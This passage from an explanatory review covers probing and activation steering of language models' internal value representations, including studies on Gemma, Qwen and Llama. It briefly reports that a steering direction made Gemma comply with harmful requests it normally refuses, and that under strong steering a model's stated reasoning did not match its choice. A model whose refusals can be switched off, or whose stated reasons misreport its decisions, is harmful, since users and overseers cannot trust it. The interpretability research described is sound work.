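Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether context changes the model's own preferences or its guess about what the user wants. A model writing a Reddit post, for example, may choose what it expects Reddit users to like. A follow-up could state in every context that the user wants the assistant's own judgment. If the exchange rates still differed across contexts, guesses about the user would be a less likely explanation.

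### Decoding a value from the network

The more demanding sense of "value weight" requires a quantity inside the model that causes its choices. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A linear probe estimates some quantity from these numbers with a weighted sum:

$$\hat u = w \cdot h + k .$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights that the researcher fits, $k$ is a constant, and $\hat u$ is the estimate. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe also works on new prompts, the hidden state contains information about the quantity in a form that is easy to extract.

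Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict each outcome's average value and variance from the model's hidden state for that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as values fitted directly to those choices. They conclude that the hidden states contain representations of utility. But a probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with value. If a model prefers outcomes that save more lives, a probe that detects the number of lives saved will predict its preferences, even if the choice depends on something else.

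In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted a value to each task, and trained probes on 4,000 tasks to predict these values from the models' internal activity. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted values was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about, did less well.

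A better test changes the preference and keeps the task fixed. Under Gemma's ordinary assistant persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than matched harmless ones. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The probe based on the text encoder still scored the harmless tasks higher, so Gemma's probe was probably not responding only to the content of the tasks. The result also suggests one way for weights to depend on context, since Gemma could use the same internal scale under different personas but place tasks at different points on it.

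### Changing the value and watching the choice

Even a good probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Activation steering tests this by adding a direction $v$ to the hidden state during a run, with a strength $\lambda$:

$$h' = h + \lambda v .$$

If the later layers respond linearly, the log-odds of the choice change in proportion to $\lambda$. *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds that this is roughly true for small steering strengths but not for larger ones, which push the hidden state outside its normal range. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also reports nearly linear responses to steering Llama 3.1 8B along directions for five kinds of moral concern.

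Gilg and colleagues report the largest change in choice frequencies. They added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, in both orders. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they steered against it and about 99% of the time when they steered towards it. These rates correspond to log-odds of about −4.6 and 4.6, a much larger change than is needed to reverse a 60/40 split. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

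This is strong evidence that the direction can control Gemma's choices, but weaker evidence that it is the model's measure of value. The same direction also made Gemma comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, so it may partly represent a general willingness to do a task. Several unrelated directions predicted the preferences too. Accurate decoding also doesn't guarantee control, since the same methods produced no comparable steering effect in Qwen, whose probe had been more accurate.

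Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B, using the game about points and pain that Keeling and colleagues devised. Probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly from the earliest layers, which is unsurprising because the prompts contain one word or the other. At the final token, a probe also explained up to 80% of the variation in pain intensity, though Bianco and Shiller fitted and tested the probes on the same prompts.

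They then steered along the direction from pain to pleasure. Before steering, the average log-odds of choosing 2 over 3 were 1.25, equivalent to a probability of about 78%. The strongest steering at one late site raised this to about 90% in one direction and lowered it to 42% in the other, while weak steering had almost no effect. Replacing the hidden state at that site with an average pain or pleasure state didn't change the log-odds at all.

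Bianco and Shiller steered the difference between pain and pleasure, not the intensity of pain, so these weak effects don't prove that the model doesn't use intensity. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also finds that the best direction for reading a concept isn't the best one for changing it. A direction that decodes the number of patients might therefore be a poor way to change the nurse's advice, even if the assistant uses that number.

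### Controls for steering moral choices

Steering can also change an answer for reasons that have little to do with value. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) identifies two directions in a Qwen model, associated with rules and consequences. Steering along one of them at moderate strength changed the log-odds of the model's moral judgments by 1.72 on average, while two random directions changed them by 0.78 and 0.64. A change of about 0.7, similar to the random effects, would move the nurse's 60% up to 75% or down to 43%, so a researcher who tried only one direction could easily mistake a random disturbance for a change in values.

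Random directions aren't a sufficient control if the direction for a rival value has the same effect. In the nurse's case, a direction for patient safety should raise the share of "report" answers, and one for confidentiality should lower it. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) builds directions for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. It concludes that the two directions are interchangeable. If so, such directions may make a model's answers more explicitly moral without favouring either theory. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Rule vs. Consequence*, which reports separate representations of rules and consequences, though the two works build their directions differently.

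A model's choice is a better outcome to measure than the wording of its answer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) finds that steering towards altruism makes a model give more to another player as well as talk more generously. With very strong steering, however, the model's stated reasoning sometimes doesn't match its final choice.

### An audit without interventions

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) observed the model's internal activity without altering it. They gave the model 54 moral prompts and used Transluce, an interpretability tool, to list the neurons that responded, each with an automatically written description. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, whatever the type of prompt. The most strongly activated of these neurons typically ranked third among all listed neurons in trolley problems,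 compared with ninth in the other prompts.

The 5% does not measure the weight of ethics in the model's decision. Neurons described as medical or legal may represent morally relevant facts, and a highly active neuron may have no effect on the answer. Dasdan and colleagues make these points themselves and describe the study as exploratory. They had no comparable non-moral prompts, so we don't know whether 5% is high. The activations also cover both the prompt and the response, so an ethics neuron may have responded to moral words in the model's own answer.

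In the behavioural results, the model recommended intervening in 19 of 31 trolley problems, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. Each dilemma had only one response, so these counts aren't sampling frequencies. The audit can suggest where to look for a tradeoff, but it can't establish that the model makes one.

### What a represented tradeoff would look like

If the nurse's assistant represents the tradeoff internally, it should have a signal that rises with the number of patients at risk, falls with the number of confidences, and combines the two at the same exchange rate as its choices. If that rate is three patients per confidence, the signal should have the same value for four patients and one confidence as for seven patients and two confidences. It should also stay the same across paraphrases that the researcher didn't use to find it.

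Changing the signal should then change the split by a predictable amount. In the earlier curve, each extra patient adds 0.5 to the log-odds. If the researcher raises the signal by as much as two extra patients would, the log-odds should rise by 1, and a 60/40 split should become about 80/20. Removing the signal should make the answer much less sensitive to both stakes.

A direction that only makes the word "report" more likely would pass part of this test. In Bianco and Shiller's experiment, steering along the difference between the output tokens 2 and 3 changed the log-odds by about 50 or more, although that direction has nothing to do with pain. The researcher therefore has to swap the answer labels between prompts and check that the signal still favours reporting. The signal also shouldn't affect unrelated choices.

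Even if the steering passes these tests, it may have changed only the danger that the model perceives, rather than the weight it gives to patient safety. A researcher can tell these apart by measuring the full stake curve with and without steering. If the model acts as though two more patients were at risk, the curve shifts but its slope stays the same. If patient safety counts for more, each additional patient has a larger effect and the slope becomes steeper. None of the steering studies above has made this comparison for a conflict between two values, so a value weight in the demanding sense remains a hypothesis.
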